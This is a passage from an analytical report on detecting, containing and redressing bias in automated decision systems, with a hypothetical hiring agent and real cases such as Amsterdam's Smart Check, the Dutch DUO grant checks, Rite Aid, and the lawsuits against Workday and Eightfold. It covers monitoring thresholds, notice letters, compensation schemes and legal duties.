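n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 0.6) + (r × (1 − r) ÷ 0.4)] ÷ (0.03 − g)²

The employer needs about 53,000 applications, or just over five months' worth, if the true gap is two points, and about 13,400, or six weeks' worth, if it is one point. Comparing true-positive rates instead of selection rates would take longer. It took about 1.6 times as many cases in an income-prediction example from Singh and colleagues.

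Five months of pure shadow mode would require recruiters to spend 1,000 hours a month reading everything. After the first month, the employer could let the agent advance people on its own and have recruiters check only its proposed rejections, which takes about 710 hours. This resembles the trial mode in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), in which people review every result. The agent's proposals still count as evidence about the gap, as long as analysts use those proposals rather than the recruiters' final decisions.

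### Whether the last point needs correcting

Of the remaining three points, two were there at launch and one comes from the change in who applies. If career breaks explain that one point, it needs correcting unless breaks predict job performance.

Huang and Hooker's main measure, conditional demographic parity, compares people who are alike on every factor the auditor accepts as legitimate. They applied it to car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. Premiums were 35.5% higher in postal areas where most residents were not white, while the state's measure of risk was only 11.6% higher. After they adjusted for risk and for being in Chicago, residents of those areas still paid $34 to $158 more a year, and all 34 companies failed. The industry had objected to an earlier analysis of these data, arguing that the state's measure was a poor substitute for each insurer's own estimate of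 risk. Statistical tests cannot settle such disputes over which factors belong in the comparison.

In the hiring case, accepting career breaks as a legitimate factor would remove the extra point from the comparison. The employer needs evidence before it does this, and the performance of its current staff may be misleading. If the agent marked down applicants with breaks, those it passed had to be stronger in other ways, so they may outperform colleagues for reasons unrelated to the break. Interviewing a random sample of the people the agent would reject gives a cleaner comparison.

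If breaks do predict performance, the employer can reasonably leave the point unchanged, but it should check whether a short skills test would provide the same information with less effect on group B. It could then apply the three-point limit to comparable applicants, as long as it also reports the full gap.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's repair to Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications the city should investigate, looked successful in testing but then seemed to fail on live cases. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so a wrong flag does real harm. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

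The city wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of each group. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that analysed the model with the city's cooperation, gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

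By the city's measure (second row), non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. By the measure in the third row, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

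To correct the model, engineers reweighted its training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among applicants who had not deserved investigation. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the journalists found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened, and the city had not checked for bias against parents. Lighthouse Reports does not describe a second trial on new applications, without consequences for applicants, before the pilot began.

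The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, though the city had built it to reduce them, and was barely better than caseworkers at picking cases that deserved investigation. One likely reason for the extra investigations is that over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. This difference doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

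The municipal research site openresearch.amsterdam gives a different account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also give different dates: June to August in Lighthouse Reports, April to August on the research site, and April to July in the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*. Lighthouse Reports cautions that the city ran the journalists' tests itself and could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

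The two accounts of bias may be compatible. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them. If the rate for women was 22% higher, the gap would be 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% range from about −0.3 to 6.9. This would suggest bias without establishing it, and an equivalence test with a limit of, say, three points would be inconclusive for lack of information.

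In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council endorsed the decision in April 2024. In March 2022, before any live test, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for the project to end. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

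Stopping was defensible, since the burden of proof lay with the city and further tests would have used real applicants. Stopping also returned the work to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but had not yet corrected.

### When averages hide changes for individuals

An update can leave selection rates unchanged while changing the answer many people get. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) examines this using records of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, covering about 11,300 weeks. The models predicted which weeks would bring more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. The researchers split the records into six periods and compared four policies: never retraining, retraining on all past data, retraining on a random part of it, and retraining on the latest period only.

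They measured stability by how many predictions flipped between one version and the next, and arbitrariness by training many versions on random resamples of the same records and checking how often they disagreed about a patient. Between consecutive versions, 0 to 7% of predictions flipped. Retraining on all past data gave the least arbitrary predictions and, together with the random part, the best accuracy. The effect on fairness was less clear:

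| Policy | Average AUC (sex analysis) | Gap in true-positive rates, by sex | Gap in true-positive rates, by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.61 | 21 points | 16 points |
| Latest period only | 0.61 | 13 points | 17 points |
| Random part of past data | 0.64 | 17 points | 13 points |
| All past data | 0.65 | 16 points | 12 points |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest period consistently widened gaps, but their figures show the smallest gap between the sexes under that policy. Predictions flipped more often for older children, girls and children from poorer or less educated households. Some of these differences are tiny. Frequent flips affected 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys, a difference of two or three children. The models were also weak, with an AUC of 0.65 at best, and predictions from weak models may flip more readily.

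For the invented employer, a 4% flip rate would give 400 applicants a month a different result. If 80 applicants from group B lost a place and 80 others from the group gained one, the group's rate would stay at 27%. Before each live stage, analysts should therefore run the old and repaired versions on the same applications, count flips in both directions for each group, and subtract the noise floor. Recruiters can then check whether a sample of the changed decisions makes sense.

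### Restoring autonomy more slowly than removing it

If the employer used the same threshold to restrict the agent and to restore its autonomy, it could keep switching between the two. If the true gap were exactly three points, about half of the monthly estimates would be above three and half below. The employer should restrict the agent when a harmful gap is plausible, and restore autonomy only when the data make such a gap implausible.

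*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) gives a statistical basis for using different standards to limit an agent and to restore its autonomy. A formal finding that a system exceeds a tolerated gap needs protection against false accusations, while an early warning should accept more false alarms to miss fewer real problems. Limiting the agent is an early-warning decision, because a missed gap does more harm than a false alarm. That imbalance also justifies requiring an equivalence test before the agent rejects people on its own again, and keeping the sequential alarms running afterwards.

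Permission should also lapse when the system changes. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends returning an agent to shadow mode after a rise in unsupported actions or a change in what the monitoring covers. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises considering revalidation after any change to models, prompts, knowledge sources or permissions. If the employer's supplier introduced a new model, the agent would return to the replay stage, even if the incident had closed a week earlier.

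### Turning the incident into a standing test

The team can keep the tests it built for the investigation and run them before each later change goes live. For the invented agent, these tests would include a sample of the affected applications with names and contact details removed, matched profiles with and without career breaks, and a memory in which testers have planted prejudiced remarks. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* found that well-meant additions to a prompt altered different behaviours in different directions, so the team should test even edits unrelated to fairness.

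Engineers who see the same test cases repeatedly may tune the agent to pass them. Someone outside the team should replace some of the cases every few months and keep the new ones private.

The comparison also needs a fixed reference. If each update is allowed to widen the gap by half a point over the previous version, six updates can add three points without any of them failing. Lonkar's rule avoids this with two comparisons. An update must beat the current version on at least one main goal by a margin set in advance, and it must not fall more than a set amount below a fixed older version on anything the organisation has chosen to protect. The employer could use as its reference the selection gap of the version that passed the equivalence test.

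### When to retire the agent

There is little evidence to guide this decision. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found that many studies call for rules on withdrawing models but few show how organisations actually do it. The invented employer could set its own conditions before the retest, when nobody yet has a result to defend. It would retire the agent if any of these held:

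1. The agent has not passed the equivalence test within 12 months of containment.
2. The same cause produces a second incident after a repair.
3. The employer can no longer measure the gap, for example because too few applicants state their group.
4. The agent can stay within the limit only with permanent human approval of rejections, and the time saved no longer covers the cost of monitoring. The agent would then save recruiters at most 290 hours a month.
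5. Another method, including recruiters working alone, chooses equally good people with a smaller gap.

The last condition requires figures for the recruiters. Shadow mode supplies these because the recruiters decide the same applications without seeing the agent's choices. If the recruiters' gap is five points and the agent's is three, retiring the agent would leave group B worse off. The employer would do better to keep the agent restricted while working to reduce both gaps. Whoever takes over the decisions, the employer should run the same monthly check of their selection rates by group.

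## Informing people and authorities and reopening decisions

Repairing or retiring the agent helps future applicants, but people it has already rejected may not know that an agent was involved. The invented employer can't be certain which of the agent's 43,280 rejections the fault caused, so it has to write to many people whom the fault never affected.

### Whom to tell, and when

These times are a workable plan for the invented employer. The law may set earlier ones.

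| Who | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters and hiring managers | As soon as the agent's limits change | What the agent may no longer do, and that its earlier scores and notes may be wrong |
| The model's supplier | The same day | The version, dates and pattern, with a request to preserve that version and check whether other customers have the same problem |
| Regulators | By any legal deadline, and otherwise before the public | The size of the gap, the limits now in place and when the next report will come |
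| Rejected applicants | Within two weeks, and again after the look-back | What happened, what remains unknown and how to get a new decision |
| The public | The day the letters go out | The same facts, with a contact for people who have moved or who gave up before applying |

US notice laws mostly concern the use of AI rather than its faults. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The state withdrew its draft rules on what the notice must contain. Similar duties begin in Colorado in January 2027 and Connecticut in October 2027. Colorado's original AI law would also have required employers to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated, but the state repealed it before it took effect.

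Legal deadlines are a strong reason to write to applicants early. In the United States, a person generally has 180 days to file a discrimination charge with the EEOC, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. When the hypothetical team acts at the end of month 6, someone rejected in month 2 may have only four to eight weeks left under the shorter limit. If the team waits two months for a full diagnosis before writing, that person could lose the right to file a charge, unless a court extends the deadline.

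### A notice for the invented case

The employer could send this letter to everyone the agent rejected, in both groups:

> You applied to us for [post] on [date], and screening software rejected your application. We have found a problem with the software and are still investigating it. Between [date] and [date], the software advanced 30% of applicants from group A, while the share it advanced from group B fell from 28% to 21%. Since [date], a recruiter has made every decision to reject an applicant. We do not yet know the full cause, or whether the problem changed the result of your application. You can ask for a new decision until [date, 90 days from now] by replying to this message or calling [number]. You do not have to give a reason or tell us which group you belong to. A recruiter who cannot see the software's result will read your application. To be considered for this job if it is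 still open, please reply by [date, 14 days from now]. If our own checks suggest that the problem affected you, we will reopen your application even if you do not ask. You can also complain to [authority] or take legal advice. The deadline for a complaint may be as short as 180 days from our original decision, and asking us for a new decision does not extend it. We will write again by [date, eight weeks from now] to tell you what we have found, even if we are still investigating.

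The letter doesn't tell anyone that they suffered discrimination, because for most recipients that would probably be false. It also avoids reassurances such as "only a small number of people were affected", which the employer could not yet support. The second letter should give the cause, if the team has found one, and the result of any new decision.

An employer could go further and promise in writing not to rely on a missed deadline while the review lasts. Its lawyers would need to draft the promise so that a court would enforce it.

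### What the employer risks by being open

An early letter may contain mistakes. If the first figures came from swapped group labels, for example, the employer would have alarmed thousands of people needlessly. The one-day data check before the incident response proceeds reduces that risk, and a letter that separates known facts from open questions is easier to correct.

The letter may also prompt lawsuits. US evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a later repair or a settlement offer to prove fault, but they don't protect an admission in an ordinary letter. The draft therefore gives dates and rates, which the employer's records would show anyway, and leaves out any conclusion about whether the employer broke the law.

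Lawyers often advise companies to test for bias under legal privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer confidential. For example, in May 2026 a magistrate judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software, refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests served legal advice rather than business, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet.

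Those conditions are hard to meet when correcting an agent. A team that uses test results to decide whether an agent can go back into use is using them for a business purpose, and a team that reports them to a regulator can no longer point to another of the facts Workday relied on. Even where privilege applies, Epstein Becker Green reads the same ruling as leaving the underlying facts about the tools' performance open to discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other.

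Testing can help an employer's defence too. California's rules allow agencies to consider whether a company tested for bias, and Connecticut's new law lets courts do the same. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact claims, but that 14 state attorneys general declared in September 2026 that such claims remain enforceable. The hypothetical employer could keep its monthly rates, traces and retests as ordinary business records that it expects to disclose, and claim legal privilege only for advice on whether it is liable.

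### Forms of redress

| Form | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New decision | The opportunity still exists, or a similar one will arise | The reviewer may repeat the error, and the job may be gone |
| Automatic reversal | The same fault undermines every decision, and reversing one takes nothing from anyone else | Some people benefit whose original decision was correct |
| Correction of records passed to others | The agent's score, note or rejection reached another system or organisation | Nobody may have kept a list of recipients |
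| Compensation | The loss is in the past | Individual losses are hard to prove, and flat sums fit some people badly |
| Right to human review | The employer cannot tell who was affected | People have to ask |

Automatic reversal works for fines but rarely for jobs. The invented employer cannot hire 43,280 people, and withdrawing an offer from someone in group A would harm a person who did nothing wrong. But the employer can reconsider applications without waiting for requests wherever the look-back finds a likely error, for example when an application did much better after engineers reran it on the launch version.

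An organisation should correct its records before anyone makes a new decision. If the agent's note "little recent experience" remains in the recruitment database, a recruiter may read it and reject the person again. An employer that shared the note with a sister company or an outside recruiter should ask them to delete it as well. EU data protection law requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

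Compensation for a lost chance can follow a simple estimate:

payment = fall in the chance of advancing × chance of a job after advancing × value of the job

Suppose a rerun shows that someone's chance of advancing fell from 70% to 25%, one in ten people who advance gets a job, and the job was worth $10,000 more than their next best option. The payment would be 0.45 × 0.1 × $10,000, or $450. This ignores distress and time spent applying, and the $10,000 is an assumption.

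A flat payment avoids these calculations but gives each person little. On the same assumptions, the 800 advances that group B lost since launch, or about 80 jobs, were worth $800,000 in total. Divided equally among all 43,280 rejections, that is about $18 each, which is far too little for those who lost a job and is not owed to most of the others. Paying only group B would raise the amount per person somewhat, but treating people differently by group carries its own legal risk.

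### Why redress on request reaches fewer people

To ask for redress, a person has to receive the letter, understand it, believe a reply is worthwhile and meet the deadline. Some people drop out at each step, and the share who do can differ between groups.

Suppose 20% of the invented employer's rejected group A applicants ask for a review but only 10% of group B's do, perhaps because they trust the employer less. If reviewers reverse 6% of the group A cases and 10% of the group B cases, about 302 people from group A and 181 from group B get a better decision. The scheme would then help more people from group A, even though it was meant to repair harm to group B. The employer should track replies by group where it can, send reminders and reopen the strongest cases itself.

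The form of a lawsuit also affects how many people it covers. Age claims against Workday are proceeding as a collective action, which people must choose to join, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs also want the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which Workday says could include millions of applicants. Members of a class that seeks damages are normally included unless they opt out. The collective and the proposed classes cover different populations, so comparing their sizes does not give a response rate.

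### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Netherlands chose automatic redress after its student finance agency, DUO, discriminated indirectly in its checks for grant fraud. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find those who were really living at home. Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, describes the process:

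1. A risk profile gave each student points for age, type of education and distance from their parents' home, then placed them in one of six risk categories.
2. DUO staff went through the resulting list and decided whom to visit.
3. An outside firm visited the address, or questioned neighbours, and wrote a report.
4. DUO decided whether the student was entitled to the grant. If not, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

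The profile didn't use ethnicity or nationality, but NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) notes that students with a migration background tend to live closer to their parents.

Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023. The minister immediately stopped the selection process and replaced it with random checks. The consultancy PwC then investigated and found it plausible that DUO had checked people in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background more often than the risk profile justified. On 1 March 2024 the minister concluded that this was indirect discrimination and apologised.

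Two further studies by Algorithm Audit helped explain it. DUO had drawn random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, which made it possible to test whether the profile predicted misuse. Age and level of education did not predict it well enough to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education.

The second study used background data from the national statistics office. The profile labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff selected them for a home visit six times as often. The manual selection therefore made the bias much worse. The researchers found no sign that individual officials had done this deliberately. Working instructions may have contributed, for instance by excluding student housing from visits.

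DUO could still use the data of only about 5,000 students, so it was these students who received a personal apology. The ministry invited them to talk, and 83 attended one of 11 meetings around the country. Some said they had felt defenceless in one of their first dealings with the state.

In November 2024 the government announced that it would reverse every fine and reclaimed grant that resulted from the selection process between 2012 and June 2023. This covers about 10,000 students and costs €47 million, an average of €4,700 each, plus €14 million to carry out. By then only 23 people had asked DUO to reopen a closed case, and about 80 others had cases in progress. A well-advertised application scheme would have drawn more requests, since nobody had yet invited students to apply, but even a hundred times as many would have left out most of the affected students.

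Ad Valvas' *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* reports an initial €200,000 for several dozen students. The main programme of reversals began in September 2025.

A second decision added compensation for the harm itself. In a letter of 2 April 2026 (Ministerie van OCW, *Studiefinanciering*, 2026), the minister accepted that the state was liable because the decisions had breached data protection law and the ban on discrimination, and because the home visits had violated students' privacy.

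| Students | Number | Fines and reclaimed grants | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visit but no penalty, 2012–2023 | About 12,000 | None | €500 |
| Home visit and penalty, 2012–2023 | About 10,000 | DUO reverses them automatically | €2,000 plus statutory interest, or an individual assessment |
| Home visit during pilots, 2009–2012 | Up to 4,000 | DUO reverses them on request | €500 or €2,000, on request |

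DUO makes the offer to the first two groups without waiting for a claim. It lacks precise records of the pilot group, so those former students have to come forward, and the ministry plans to reach them only through DUO's website. This group is likely to have the lowest uptake, regardless of how badly DUO treated them.

### Why students did not have to prove individual harm

The main reason was legal. On 29 October 2024 a Dutch court annulled one student's penalty because discrimination in the selection process had made the evidence from the home visit unlawful. DUO had no other evidence in such cases and could not establish years later where someone had lived. The minister expected every similar decision to fail in court for the same reason, whether or not the student had a migration background or had broken the rules.

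Acting without waiting for requests was also cheaper than handling them one by one, and the government did not want students to have to bring lawsuits it expected them to win. The minister took into account that the authorities had failed to act on earlier warnings.

Some students who cheated will therefore get their money back, and compensation too. The government called this undesirable but accepted it.

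Accepting the flat offer settles a student's claim for good. A student who had a penalty can refuse it and seek an individual assessment, but then loses the flat offer permanently, has to prove the damage and may receive less. The ministry has set aside €4 million for independent legal help with that choice. Students who had only a home visit cannot ask for an individual assessment, because the ministry assumes that they suffered no further loss.

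Compensation should cost about €80 million, roughly half of it for administration, so even a simple scheme can be expensive to run. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some students question whether it can be objective. The ministry aimed to start after summer 2026 and finish in 2030, up to 18 years after the decisions it is reversing automatically.

The same approach would only partly suit the hiring case. Every DUO penalty rested on tainted evidence, and the state could cancel one without taking anything from another student. Most of the invented agent's rejections, however, would probably have happened even without the bias. The employer could still copy other parts of the approach, such as acting without waiting for applicants to come forward and not asking them to prove what only its own records can show.

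### Rite Aid's order to notify and delete

A regulator can also require a company to notify people and delete data. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition cameras meant to spot suspected shoplifters. The commission alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers, more often in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. It also alleged that staff then followed people or told them to leave. Because the case settled, no court tested those allegations at trial.

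The order bans Rite Aid from using such technology for five years. EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* explains that the company must delete the images it collected and any algorithms built from them. If Rite Aid later uses a biometric system, it must tell people when it enrols them or acts against them, investigate complaints and answer them in writing. An outside assessor must review its information security, and its chief executive must certify compliance every year.

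These notices protect future customers. The order did not compensate people whom staff had already confronted, and deleting the images makes it harder for those people to prove what happened. An organisation facing a similar order should ask the regulator whether it can use the data to find and inform the people it wronged before deleting the data.

Rite Aid was in bankruptcy when it settled, so the agreement also needed court approval, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The order appears to remain in force, but Rite Aid has little business left for it to cover, because the company went bankrupt again in 2025 and closed its last stores that October.

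### Duties under the EU AI Act

For high-risk systems such as hiring agents, the EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Provider | Design systems that keep learning after launch so that biased outputs do not feed into later inputs, as far as possible, and deal with any feedback loop that remains |
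| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and inform deployers; if it poses a risk, investigate the cause and tell the authorities |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system; if it may pose a risk, tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend its use |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
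| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects a person, and the main elements of that decision |

Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination in hiring can qualify even if nobody is physically harmed. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which partly eases the conflict between reporting quickly and being sure of the facts. Before informing the authority, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause, so wiping the agent's memory on the first day might break the rule.

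Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's "digital omnibus" amendments of November 2025 move the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Employers should check these dates against the current text of the Act.

The postponement covers Articles 15, 20 and 26. Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in a part of the Act that kept its August 2026 start date, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also postponed. On that reading, none of the six duties yet applies to a hiring agent in practice. Even after the postponed rules take effect, the Act will generally cover a private employer's existing system only if its design changes significantly.

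Laws older than the AI Act already apply. EU equality law forbids direct and indirect discrimination in hiring, however an employer makes its decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, and where it allows them, it usually gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a person subject to such a decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. The Dutch state accepted liability to DUO's students under laws of this kind, without relying on the AI Act.

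### Whether the supplier or the employer is responsible

An applicant harmed by an AI agent that an employer bought from a supplier may not know which of the two to blame. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions. No court has found that its tools discriminated against anyone.

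| Date | What happened | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Judge Rita Lin lets claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent | The theory is legally possible if the allegations are true |
| May 2025 | Lin provisionally allows a nationwide age collective | Applicants can receive notice and join |
| March 2026 | Lin rules that the federal ban on disparate impact by age protects job applicants | A point of law in this case |
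| June 2026 | Lin allows claims under California law | Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, if the plaintiffs prove it |
| July 2026 | Lin refuses Workday an immediate appeal on the age ruling | The case continues |
| November 2026 | Workday opposes the classes and asks Lin to break up the age collective | Nothing yet; the hearing is on 9 March 2027 |

Most of the rulings are on motions to dismiss. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a company filing such a motion argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if everything in the complaint were true. If the company loses the motion, the case continues, but the court has not decided whether the allegations are accurate.

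"Agent" here has its legal meaning, someone who acts on another's behalf. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* reports that the court found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, and that the degree of automation mattered to this conclusion. A supplier whose product rejects people without a recruiter's decision may therefore be at greater legal risk than one whose product only summarises CVs.

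The June ruling went further under California law. Maatman and colleagues report that Workday can be liable independently of its customers, because a supplier can be held liable for its own part in regulated activity. Lin also allowed a claim that the tools screened people out for signs of disability, such as medical leave. The career-break problem in the invented case could lead to a similar claim.

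In its November filings, Workday argues that for the great majority of the people who joined the age collective, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored or ranked them. It says that 112 of the employers had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants to both groups report the same rejections or silence. It adds that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. These are one side's arguments, as Bot Mutiny stresses, but an applicant cannot answer them without records that only the employer or supplier holds.

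*Kistler v. Eightfold* tests a different legal route that does not require proof of bias. In January 2026, two job applicants sued the hiring platform Eightfold under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law that lets people see and dispute reports that companies compile about them. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they allege that Eightfold assembled their personal data and assessed them without the disclosures and consent the law requires.

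Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company argues it supplies software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, and that in July it denied compiling files on applicants from third-party sources. Mills still described the question as open on 1 October. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could gain a right to see and correct what a hiring platform holds about them, which would let some find errors before they are rejected.

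Neither case gives an employer a reason to leave redress to its supplier. In *Mobley*, the magistrate judge found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controls its customers' applicant data, while some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. To avoid a similar impasse, the invented employer should use its contract to require the supplier to keep old model versions, report faults that other customers find, and hand over traces within a fixed number of days.
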